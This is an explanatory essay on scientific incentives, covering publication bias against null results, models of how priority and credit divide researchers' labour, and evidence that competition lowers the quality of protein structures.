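The defence of bold conclusions therefore applies to claims made to the public only if someone also explains how weak the evidence is. Scientists write the abstracts and approve the press releases, so they can't leave this explanation entirely to journalists. They can speak to policymakers before they are certain, because even a 10% chance of serious harm may be good reason to act, as Hunt's supporters might say of BPA. But policymakers can't weigh that risk properly if scientists present it as a 90% chance.

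## Publication bias against null and negative results

Scientists are more likely to write up and publish positive results than null results, which show no clear effect, or negative results, which count against the hypothesis. This publication bias can mislead readers, who never see the missing results. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the "file drawer problem". Sparks recounts in *Prying Open the File Drawer* (2009) that Rosenthal imagined a worst case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers.

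Suppose 100 teams each test whether a supplement improves memory, when in fact it has no effect. At a false positive rate of 5%, about five teams will get a positive result. If only those five publish, readers will find five papers that all report a benefit, even though all 100 teams may have been honest. A reader who assumes these were the only studies will calculate that, if the supplement did nothing, the chance of five positive results was about one in three million. The effect will also look substantial. If each team tested 50 people, the five published estimates would average about 0.3 standard deviations, because smaller estimates would rarely have been significant.

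### Why authors leave null results in the drawer

To find out where null results disappear, researchers need a list of studies compiled before the results were known. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used the records of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. TESS rejects most proposals and requires adequate statistical power, so its null results don't simply come from poor or tiny studies. The study traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012 and sorted them by how far the results supported the researchers' hypotheses.

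| Result | Experiments | Written up | Published | Published, among those written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 96% | 62% | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 35% | 21% | 59% |

Most null results went unpublished because researchers never wrote them up. Once a study was written up, its chance of publication hardly depended on whether the result was null or strong. If researchers had written up null results as often as strong ones, and journals had accepted the same share of null papers as they actually did, the gap in publication rates would have shrunk from 41 percentage points to about 5.

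This calculation probably understates any bias against null results at the journals, because authors presumably wrote up the null results they thought most publishable. There were also only 17 such papers, too few to rule out a moderate bias among editors.

Franco and colleagues also classified replies from 26 authors who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of publication, even if they found them interesting themselves. Nine had lost interest or given priority to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit.

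Credit incentives explain much of why null results go unpublished. Writing a paper that journals will probably reject takes time away from one that could help its author get a job. But researchers who cared about truth rather than credit might drop null results too, especially if they didn't realise that others were likely to repeat the failed experiment.

The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all said that null results were valuable. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of the publisher's report, covers the concerns of 1,489 researchers who thought it important to share null results but had not tried to. Among them, 69% expected journals to reject such papers, 52% didn't know where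 to send them, 35% expected fewer citations, 32% saw no incentive, and only 13% feared for their careers.

Researchers may be too pessimistic about whether journals will accept null results. In a survey about null results, 58% of researchers who had submitted a paper based mainly on them said a journal had accepted their latest one, though people who answer such a survey may be unusually keen to publish null results. Acceptance can also take a long time. One medical researcher in Denmark described trying twelve journals over more than two years and finally having to make the paper sound less negative.

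There is less evidence about how readers respond to null results. *Being positive about negative data*, a guide from the publisher Karger, warns that null results usually attract fewer citations. In the Springer Nature survey, 5% of respondents who had published null results said their citation metrics had suffered.

### How other researchers judge null results

Authors who expect null results to be received poorly have some reason to. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of hypothetical studies. One described a trial that gave low-income students $8,000 towards a degree. Some economists read that the money had raised the graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points, a statistically significant result, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points, a null result. Both versions had the same sample size and the same standard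 error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

On average, the economists gave studies with null results a 14 percentage point lower chance of publication, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated these studies lower in quality and importance. Journal editors showed a penalty of similar size.

In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers wrongly rated null results as much less precise than significant ones, even though the standard errors were identical. In the student aid example, the standard error of 2.9 points gives the null result a 95% confidence interval from −4.6 to 6.8, so the money might have helped a lot. But the interval for the significant result is just as wide, from 0.9 to 12.3. Credit doesn't explain this error well, since the people making it had nothing to gain.

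Only 3.4% of the economists invited to the main experiment completed it, and they predicted what journals would do instead of making real decisions. But Chopra and colleagues cite a study of real submissions by Brodeur and others, which suggests that authors and reviewers both contribute to the bias. Test statistics in the submitted papers already clustered around the significance threshold, and reviewers then favoured results that passed it.

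### Antidepressant trials

Publication bias can also arise where money matters more than credit. Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify the main outcome in advance and report the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published literature.

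The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. The other 36 trials were negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, and three were published with their negative or questionable results. The remaining 11 were presented as positive, with a favourable result highlighted instead of the planned main outcome. Doctors who read the journals would therefore have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when only 51% had. The drugs did work better than a placebo, but by 0.31 standard deviations, not the 0.41 calculated from the published articles. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

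Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven (47%) of the 15 that were not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. Turner and colleagues think that rules requiring companies to register trials publicly played a major role in the improvement, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway. The sample is small, and the five trials of a single drug, vilazodone, account for most of the missing results.

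### How false claims become accepted as fact

Scientists seldom accept a claim because of one paper, so further evidence might correct false positives. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled this process in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*. In their model, scientists test a claim repeatedly, and everyone updates their confidence in it after each published result. Testing stops when they are confident enough to treat the claim as an established fact or to reject it. They know how often studies go wrong, but they don't allow for publication bias.

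If studies have a power of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, each published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.05, or 16. Each published negative result divides them by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. The table applies these rules to a reader who starts out 50% confident that the useless supplement works, then reads the five positive papers and some of the 95 negative ones.

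| Negative results published | Reader's confidence that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 15 | less than 0.01% |

A fairly small number of negative papers therefore makes the difference between near-certainty that the supplement works and near-certainty that it doesn't. If journals publish every positive result, the share of negative results that would leave readers' confidence in a false claim unchanged on average is

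a × ln(W/a) / [(1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − W))]

where a is the false positive rate and W is statistical power. This gives 9% in the example. It gives 15% if power is 0.6, and 37% if power is 0.24, the average for small effects in the reviews that Smaldino and McElreath collected.

The safe share is higher than this break-even point, because a chance run of early positive results can still get a false claim accepted. In Nissen and colleagues' simulations with a power of 0.8, many false claims became accepted when journals published fewer than 20% to 30% of negative results, depending on how much evidence scientists demanded. With questionable research practices, some false claims can become accepted even when journals publish every result, for example if the true false positive rate is 25% but readers think it is 5%.

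Real publication rates fall on both sides of these thresholds. Nissen and colleagues calculate from the older antidepressant trials that negative results were published as negative at little more than 10% of the rate for positive ones. In the TESS experiments, null results were published at about a third of the rate for strong ones, which should usually be high enough to meet the threshold for well-powered studies that report their analyses honestly.

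Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not solve the problem. If journals publish only five of the 95 negative results, another 100 studies of the supplement will make readers even more confident that it works. In some of the simulations, stricter standards led scientists to accept more false claims. They rarely rejected true claims, since publication bias favours the positive results that support them.

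The model may be too pessimistic in some respects. Scientists often lose interest in a claim before settling it, and they may re-examine a false "fact" when it conflicts with other findings. Negative results also become more surprising, and perhaps easier to publish, once most people believe a claim. For example, early papers on body symmetry in evolutionary ecology all reported that more symmetrical animals were more attractive or mated more successfully, but negative findings later became more common. When Nissen and colleagues changed the model so that negative results became easier to publish as confidence in a claim rose, the simulated scientists accepted far fewer false claims.

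### Whether journals should publish everything

In Nissen and colleagues' model, publishing more negative results always helps, partly because the model leaves out the time and effort of writing and reading papers. Defenders of selective publication give more weight to that time and effort.

*Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (De Winter and Happee, 2013) simulated repeated studies of an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, with 50 people in each. Under its selective rule, journals publish a result only if it differs significantly from the average of everything published so far. Forty papers published under this rule estimated the effect as accurately as 68 papers did when journals published everything. The rule is self-correcting because if the published papers overestimate the effect, low results are the most likely to qualify, and they bring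 the average down.

Journals tend to favour results that differ from zero. When de Winter and Happee simulated this preference, the simulated literature overestimated the effect by about a third, and publishing more papers did not remove the error. They say they do not encourage selective publication, because many fields probably don't correct themselves in the way their argument requires.

Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014), in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, replied that the comparison ignores how much research has to be done. Scientists had to run about 704 studies on average to produce those 40 selected papers. Publishing all 704 would have given an estimate about three times as precise. Van Assen and colleagues also simulated a case with no real effect. Scientists who published everything could rule out even a small effect after about four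 studies, whereas those who published selectively needed 114.

De Winter and Happee want to learn as much as possible from each paper published, while van Assen and colleagues want to learn as much as possible from each study conducted. For clinical trials, van Assen and colleagues clearly have the better argument, since running a trial takes far more time and money than reading about it. Their argument is weaker for quick online experiments, but even there, hiding results means other people will repeat the work.

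*Which Findings Should Be Published?* (Frankel and Kasy, 2022) argues that when journal space is scarce, the results most useful to people making decisions are those that change beliefs enough, and that these need not be positive.

For example, suppose a government will pay for the grants in the student aid study if it expects them to raise the graduation rate by at least 3.5 percentage points. In some versions of Chopra and colleagues' experiment, experts had predicted an effect of 0.2 points, and in others 5.7, with a standard deviation of 3.2 in both. If we treat that standard deviation as the government's own uncertainty, we can combine each prediction with each result.

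| Experts predicted | Decision without the study | Expected effect after the null result | Expected effect after the significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | Don't pay | 0.7: don't pay | 3.7: pay |
| 5.7 points | Pay | 3.2: don't pay | 6.2: pay |

Under Frankel and Kasy's argument, a result deserves journal space if it changes the decision. Only the significant result does so when experts predicted almost no effect, and only the null result when they predicted a large one. The economists in Chopra and colleagues' experiment expected journals to do the opposite and penalize a null result more when experts had predicted a large effect. The argument therefore can't justify the penalty they expected.

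Frankel and Kasy add that precise null results can be worth publishing for the sake of future research. They also acknowledge that when journals select surprising results, the usual statistical calculations are no longer valid for the papers that appear. To keep those calculations valid, journals would have to ignore the findings when deciding what to publish, as they do when they accept Registered Reports before the results are known.

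The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Frankel told the American Economic Association that highlighting surprising studies helps "if we can't get to the first-best world where all data is published". Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, traces the conflicting advice to different aims, valid statistics and usefulness for decisions, and discusses a system in which different outlets serve different functions. For instance, scientists could post every result in a public archive while leading journals highlighted the surprising ones.

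Archives of this kind already exist, but Nissen and colleagues point out that researchers have little reason to write up negative findings if they get little credit for them. Prominent journals would still bring more credit, so authors would still be tempted to make their results look surprising. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) extends Frankel and Kasy's model to researchers who can secretly manipulate their findings. If journals publish only results above a fixed cutoff, researchers whose results fall just short have a strong reason to cheat. The best policy in the model is to raise the cutoff but publish some results below it at random. Even a journal that cares only about surprising findings should therefore publish some unsurprising ones, because this gives authors less reason to manipulate their results.

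## The case that credit is worth its costs

Philosophers who defend credit can accept that it makes individual scientists hurry or exaggerate. They think science as a whole does better when the desire for credit spreads scientists across different methods.

### Why credit-seekers spread out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so every chemist, being rational, uses X-rays. They have still not found the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

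The chemists in a neighbouring country are ruthless egoists who want a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of the prize is therefore the chance that the method works divided by the number of people using it. With n chemists on X-rays and m on models, an X-ray chemist will switch if

P₂(m + 1) / (m + 1) > P₁(n) / n

where P₁(n) and P₂(m) are the chances that X-rays and models succeed with that many people. In the simplest version, each chance rises quickly with the first few people and then levels off, along the curve p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the most the method could ever achieve, and k measures how much each extra person helps. Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods never both succeed.

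He gives no numbers, so suppose there are 20 chemists, that X-rays have at most a 60% chance of success and models at most 30%, and that k is 0.3 for both. If everyone uses X-rays, each chemist has a 3% chance of the prize. The first to switch to models has a 7.8% chance, despite using the worse method. Others follow until nobody can improve their chance by switching.

| Who decides | Chemists on X-rays / models | Chance of finding the structure |
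|---|---|---|
| Chemists who each pick the better method | 20 / 0 | 60% |
| Credit-seekers | 14 / 6 | 84% |
| A perfect planner | 11 / 9 | 86% |

Scientists who seek credit do nearly as well as the planner, but too many of them choose the popular method. The fourteenth X-ray chemist adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success, and would add 1.3 points by building models instead. But switching methods would cut that chemist's own chance of the prize from 4.2% to 3.8%.

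Dividing researchers among methods is harder if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher models this with an S-shaped curve. If six of the same 20 chemists are enough to realize a method's full potential, a lone model-builder would have a 2.2% chance of winning the prize, so nobody leaves X-rays. If two people moved together, each would have a 3.9% chance, and others would follow until the split was again 14 to 6. In this version of the model, no other split does better. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy can help, because a laboratory head who changes methods takes the graduate students along.

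He extends the argument to rival theories. Suppose the evidence makes one theory 51% likely to be true and its rival 49%. Working on the right theory together has value u₁, and working on the wrong one together costs as much. Dividing the field gives a chance p of settling the question, which has a smaller value u₂. Dividing is then better if

p × u₂ > (0.51 − 0.49) × u₁

so even a 10% chance of settling the question is enough if u₂ is half of u₁. Scientists who want posterity to remember them as early champions of the winning theory would divide themselves about 51 to 49.

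The comparison with truth-seekers is less favourable to credit than it looks. Kitcher's high-minded chemists judge each method on its merits and ignore what their colleagues are doing. A truth-seeker in Bright's sense, who wants the community to find the answer, would notice that the first person to move from X-rays to models raises the chance of success from 60% to 68%. If such truth-seekers could see how many people were using each method, they would keep moving until they reached the planner's split. In the version with a critical mass, they would also leave X-rays alone, where a credit-seeker would not. Kitcher anticipates this reply, but he regards such truth-seeking as an altruistic ideal, different from what philosophers usually mean by individual rationality, and he wants to know how well imperfectly altruistic people could do. His argument therefore shows that credit can substitute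 for public spirit, but it doesn't show that credit is better.

### What the priority rule adds

Kitcher's prize goes to one person, but he doesn't consider what should happen when two methods both succeed. Strevens does, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. He treats any reward scheme as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that the priority rule does this especially well.

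Suppose that programme A has a 75% chance of success and programme B, independently, a 40% chance, and that members of each programme share its credit equally. If every success earned full credit, scientists would divide about 65 to 35 between A and B, in proportion to those chances. This assumes that the chances stay fixed, although in reality they would change as people moved. Under the priority rule, only the first programme to succeed earns credit. If each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the division becomes 71 to 29, and if A is always first, it becomes 88 to 12. The rule therefore draws people towards the stronger programme, which makes sense if a second discovery of the same thing is worth little.

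In practice, the runner-up still gets some credit. If it loses only 21%, as losing teams do in structural biology, effort divides 66 to 34, almost the same as if every success earned full credit. Either the priority rule does less to allocate effort than Strevens's argument suggests, or scientists respond to something that citations don't measure, such as prizes.

Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the priority rule no longer looks like a fair reward for the benefits people produce once we consider how news of a discovery spreads through a scientific community, which takes time. This also matters for how scientists divide their work among methods, because a scientist who expects a better-known rival to get the credit has less reason to take up a neglected method.

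### Effort and its misallocation

Defenders of credit also say that it makes scientists work harder. Zollman tested both claims with an economic model of scientists' choices in *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, a 2016 talk that became a journal article in 2018. He concluded that the desire for credit may increase effort but may also misallocate it between competing research programmes.

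The desire for credit can give a scientist more reason to work on a question than the desire to see it answered. Suppose ten scientists could work on a question, each with an independent 20% chance of answering it. If nine are already working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86.6%, and a tenth raises it to 89.3%. A truth-seeker who doesn't mind who finds the answer gains only those 2.7 percentage points by joining, and may reasonably choose not to. A credit-seeker who joins, and is as likely as anyone else to be first, has an 8.9% chance of getting the credit. If they value the credit as much as the truth-seeker values the answer, they have more than three times as much reason to join.

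The extra effort is often worthwhile, since many people besides scientists benefit from a cure or a new material. But a scientist seeking credit would also choose this question over one that nobody is studying and that they have an 8% chance of answering, even though working on the neglected question would contribute three times as much. This is because scientists get credit for finding an answer first, even when someone else would have found it without them. The chemists crowd into work on X-rays for the same reason.

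Credit increases effort when scientists find the work a burden and would otherwise leave it to colleagues, but not when they enjoy it enough to do it anyway. Scientists who seek credit divide themselves among methods better than people who all choose the one that looks best, but worse than public-spirited people who know what their colleagues are doing.

Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, show that two apparent injustices people often complain about can correct this crowding: certain questions earn more credit than they deserve, and certain researchers get more than their share. In their model, either can make a community more productive. For example, if the chemists earned about 1.7 times as much credit for finding the structure with models as for finding it with X-rays, the credit-seekers would settle at the planner's split of 11 to 9. Two people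 who found the same structure by different methods would get different rewards, but the community would be more likely to find it.

### Credit for sharing early

Scientists now mostly publish what they find, although competition for credit might be expected to make them keep secrets. Surveys suggest that over 90% of them recognise a norm of sharing results, which the sociologist Robert Merton called communism. In 1610, by contrast, Galileo used an anagram to announce that he had seen Saturn as a triple star, his first sight of its rings. The anagram secured his priority without helping his rivals.

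Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that credit can explain the norm of sharing results. In his model, scientists race to complete a project with several stages, each publishable on its own. A scientist who finishes a stage can publish it and claim the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next stage. Whoever finishes the last stage publishes and gets the credit for every stage that nobody has published.

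Heesen proves that credit-seekers will publish each stage of a project as soon as they complete it if earlier stages earn at least as much credit for their difficulty as later ones, where difficulty is measured by how long a scientist takes to complete the stage. He also shows that scientists who know nothing about game theory would learn to share if they occasionally tried a different strategy and kept it when it brought more credit.

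If the condition fails, a scientist can gain by hiding a result. In one of his examples, two equally able scientists work on a project with two stages worth 16 points each, and the second stage takes a third as long as the first. If both share, each expects 16 points. If one hides the first result while the other shares, the one who hides it expects 17 points and the other expects 15. So both hide their results, and each still expects 16, but by the same figures the project takes about 19% longer. If the slow first stage earned 24 of the 32 points, a scientist who hid its result would expect only 14.5, so both would share.

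Strevens disagrees that credit is enough. He thinks each scientist is better off keeping results secret until they have published everything they can from them, even though all would be better off if everyone shared. Scientists therefore need something like a social contract, in his view. The history of the laser gives him some support. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory behind it and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper had spurred on other teams. Strevens also points out that credit for papers doesn't encourage people to share raw data or details of their methods. Heesen agrees that scientists share much less of this material, and says the remedy is to give credit for whatever we would like them to share.

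In his model, however, each stage is either finished or not, and nobody publishes a first stage that turns out to be wrong. But rewarding researchers for publishing each step as soon as possible also rewards them for publishing it before checking it properly, and early disclosure helps rivals only if they can build on what they read.

### How much haste would cancel the benefit

We can compare the benefit of spreading out with the cost of haste. If everyone works on programme A, suppose its chance of success is 80%. If some people move to B, A's chance falls to 75% and B has an independent 40% chance. At least one succeeds with a chance of

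1 − (0.25 × 0.60) = 0.85

Now suppose that credit, which produced the split, also makes scientists less careful, so that fewer of their reported successes are real. The community still gains as long as the share that are real falls by less than

1 − 0.80/0.85 = 5.9%

For example, if 90% of reported successes would be real without the split, the split has no benefit if it lowers that share below 84.7%. The table shows how this margin changes with B's chance of success, and includes the chemists from the earlier example.

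| Case | Chance of success together | Chance of success after spreading out | Fall in reliability that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has a 20% chance | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| B has a 40% chance | 80% | 85% | 5.9% |
| B has a 60% chance | 80% | 90% | 11.1% |
| Kitcher's chemists | 60% | 84% | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for credit is strongest where the favourite method could easily fail and the alternative, if it failed, would probably do so for different reasons. If A and B rest on the same mistaken assumption, they will tend to fail together, and pursuing both will gain less than the table suggests.

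The calculation treats a false success as worthless but harmless. If a false success does as much harm as a real one does good, and 90% would have been real, the margin in the main example shrinks from 5.9% to 2.6%. Other simplifications understate the case for credit. The calculation ignores the extra effort that credit encourages and the value of an earlier answer, and it attributes all the haste to credit, although truth-seekers would tolerate some errors too. In the worked example based on Heesen's model of speed, credit lowered the share of results that replicate from 58% to 33%, a loss far larger than any margin in the table. But the payoffs in that example were also invented, and nobody has measured both the loss and the benefit in the same field.

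### Why the same rule discourages replication

Kitcher assumes that his chemists can tell whether an answer is correct as soon as they see it. In his model of rival theories, he makes what he calls the "very optimistic assumption" that a theory that overcomes all its problems is true, which rules out false positives. In *Novelty versus Replicability*, Romero (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence depends on strong assumptions of this kind, and that evidence about how often findings replicate gives reason to doubt them.

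He adds that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, because someone who repeats a study is not the first to report the result. The rule prevents duplicated effort by treating a second discovery as worth little, which is reasonable only if the first was sound. As a result, it also removes the reward for checking.

A strict priority rule could undo the benefit of variety just when the field most needs it. Suppose an X-ray team announces a structure that is wrong. If everyone accepts the announcement, the model-builders who might have exposed the mistake can no longer win the prize and have a reason to move to another problem. In the break-even example, programmes A and B would both succeed 30% of the time if both carried on to the end. Agreement between two different methods would be good evidence that the answer was right, but the rule gives the slower team no credit for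 providing that evidence.

The philosopher David Hull thought credit would encourage checking anyway, because scientists who build on a colleague's result suffer if it is wrong. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, call the failure of so many published findings an anomaly for this argument, and object that its defenders looked only at science at its most successful. Hull's mechanism probably works well where the next experiment can't succeed unless the last one was right. But many findings that failed to replicate were in fields where researchers can cite a result without depending on it.

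Romero qualifies Kitcher and Strevens's defence rather than rejecting it. Rewarding novelty may still distribute scientists well across research projects, but it is a poor way to check whether their findings are true.

### Whether something else could supply the variety

The defence would be much weaker if a field could get the same variety without competition for credit. An institute that wanted six model-builders could simply hire six and pay them the same salary whether or not they succeeded. But outsiders can't easily tell an unlucky scientist from an idle one. Employers who reward results avoid this problem but make risky projects unattractive.

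Leaving the choice of rewards to scientists doesn't solve the problem either. The biologist Carl Bergstrom points out that scientists themselves, not an outside planner, decide whom to hire, promote and honour. He and his colleagues proved that in a simple model, scientists set rewards that lead to less risk-taking than would be best. Selection may also reduce risk-taking. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), laboratories that accumulate credit place more students, and this can favour safe research with steady rewards.

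Credit may be especially bad at producing the right number of risk-takers. In Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick*, a scientist chooses a project's chance of success and its impact if it succeeds, and both affect how long the project takes. Expected credit per unit of time is chance of success × impact × speed. Doubling the credit for all work doubles this quantity for every project, so the best choice stays the same. That choice depends on what kind of work suits the scientist, not on what anyone else is doing. Unlike Kitcher's chemists, who have a reason to leave a crowded method, scientists in this model have no added reason to take up bold research when too few are doing it. Heesen considers a possible solution but thinks it has major drawbacks.

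Differences in temperament may spread scientists across research approaches better than credit does. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who don't need a prize to spread out. Mavericks avoid approaches that others have already examined, and followers imitate those approaches. Mixed groups did well because the mavericks stimulated the followers to discover more.

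Kitcher's historical examples fit this explanation at least as well as they fit his. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley held on to phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Kitcher thinks science benefited from having a few such people, but he doesn't show that they acted for credit, and he says that perseverance and personal or national loyalties can also help to divide a field. His examples are therefore good evidence that variety is valuable, but only weak evidence that credit produces it. Still, a field may not have the right number of stubborn people, and they may not be stubborn about the right things.

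Planning could fill some of the gaps. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of labour depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. A funding agency can reserve money for a neglected method, but to choose the amount well, it would need to know how likely each method is to succeed and how much adding researchers would help. Scientists seeking credit need the same information, and Kitcher admits that their judgements are much less exact than his model assumes. But thousands of scientists can each act on their own judgement, so a field that relies on them is less exposed to one committee's mistake.

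Planning should be easiest where the researchers are AI agents, because a designer can assign them to different methods without offering them any reward. The designer would still have to decide how many agents to assign to each method. *A Society of Researchers* (2026), on designing institutions for populations of such agents, cites Kitcher's paper.

### Changing what earns credit

A field can reform credit without abolishing it. The models suggest that what scientists get credit for matters more than the total amount. If every discovery earned half as much credit, the chemists would still divide 14 to 6, because they compare one method with another. The scientist in Heesen's model of speed would hurry just as much, for the same reason. Smaller rewards would mainly reduce effort, or give other motives more influence.

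Cutting credit only for flawed work is more promising. The hurried scientist would slow down, and the chemists would still divide between the two methods as before if both were equally prone to error. If one method were more error-prone, some chemists would leave it, which might be a good thing. Credit for replications would give the slower team a reason to continue after a rival's announcement. In principle, these changes could remove much of the haste in a field while preserving most of its variety.

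But scientists who care only about credit have little reason to make these changes, and people who have succeeded under the existing rules may lose by changing them. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard argue that a community can't set up, maintain or reform good rules for credit unless a significant proportion of its members care about the truth for its own sake. They add that reviewing papers well and making data easy for others to use are rarely in a scientist's own interest. In *Incentivizing Replication is Insufficient to Safeguard Default Trust*, Desmond argues that models of credit-seekers can't explain why scientists trust one another's claims by default, and that policy should therefore not focus only on incentives.

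This limits the defence of credit more than it refutes it. Kitcher himself thought it would be very surprising if the existing institutions of science were the best ones, since people with quite different aims had designed them. He ended his paper by calling on philosophers to help change them.

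## Evidence on whether competition for priority lowers quality

In the race models, scientists who fear a rival publish worse work. This prediction is hard to test because important problems may attract more teams and also be harder. Crowded problems may also attract ambitious people who would be careless on any problem. A good test therefore needs differences in competition that don't come from the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the scientists. It also needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how much attention a paper gets, which rules out citations.

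*Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, is the most detailed attempt to test whether competition for priority lowers quality. It covers structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

### An objective measure of quality

To find a protein's shape, scientists usually grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and fit a model of the atoms to the pattern the rays make. Better crystals and better models take time. Journals require authors to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of the structure's quality.

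Hill and Stein combine three of these measures into an index. The first is resolution, the finest detail in the data, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms scientists can make out individual atoms, and above 4 the positions of individual atoms are meaningless. The second is how well the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third is the number of places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means a mistake. Authors can't manipulate these measures, and none of them depends on how interesting the protein is.

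Hill and Stein also needed to know which proteins had looked promising before anyone solved their structures. They predicted how highly cited each structure's paper would be from features that scientists could see in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They call this prediction the project's potential. It explains only about 18% of the variation in citation rank.

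### Worse structures for more promising proteins

Hill and Stein compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, teams raced each other to solve about 10% of the promising proteins, compared with 6% of the others. Teams working on the promising proteins took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, a process that typically takes 1.8 years, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations worse.

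The quality gap between promising and less promising proteins was still about half a standard deviation when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because careless scientists prefer promising proteins. Promising proteins might also be harder to solve. Larger proteins are generally harder, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about a tenth.

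To account for difficulty that size doesn't capture, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of proteins, partly to make related ones easier for other scientists to solve. These groups rarely publish papers, so they have much less reason to race.

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures in the sample | 16,215 | 4,219 |
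| Share with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Time spent on promising proteins, compared with others | 2.5 months less | 2 months more |
| Quality of promising proteins, compared with others | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.3 standard deviations lower |

The groups' structures were also somewhat worse for promising proteins. If that is because these proteins are harder, competition accounts for the remaining 0.4 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories. If it is because the groups also race a little, competition could account for nearly all of the 0.7. Hill and Stein prefer 0.4 as a cautious estimate, which is equivalent to about 0.2 ångströms of resolution. Drug designers need a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures are not that good.

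The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty affects both kinds of laboratory equally, which may not be true. A university team might persist with an important protein that crystallises badly, because even a blurred structure could get into a leading journal. A structural genomics group with a long list of targets could move on to the next one. University laboratories would then produce worse structures of promising proteins even if they didn't rush.

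The evidence on time is weaker than the evidence on quality. Structural genomics groups deposited their structures about a year sooner than ordinary laboratories, probably because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and the quality of their structures was no lower. The archive also doesn't record how long anyone spent growing crystals.

A more direct test found, puzzlingly, that structures that actually ended in a race took five months less than others but were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a noisy measure of competition, since scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not there is one. They therefore use whether a protein is human as a stand-in for competition, because human proteins have medical uses that attract more teams. They estimate that the extra competition for human proteins lowers quality by about 0.2 standard deviations.

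Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should shrink the effects on time and quality in the same proportion. The effect of actual races is about a twelfth as large as the estimate based on human proteins for time, but only about a four-hundredth as large for quality. Perhaps better teams end up in races, which would hide some of the harm, or perhaps human proteins are harder to solve for reasons unrelated to competition.

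### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked scientists to imagine a project with some early results. They randomly told some scientists that there was less than a 10% chance that another team was working on something very similar, and others that the chance was above 90%.

Among 309 structural biologists, those with a likely rival expected to take 11 months to submit a paper, compared with 17 months for those without one. They also said which of six precautions they would take before submitting, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. A likely rival lowered the average score for these precautions by 3.4%, and by 5% to 10% for the two most substantial ones, repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments.

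These scientists expected to save a third of their time while giving up very few checks. Some may have planned to put other projects aside and work harder, which defenders of priority consider a benefit of competition. Others may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks.

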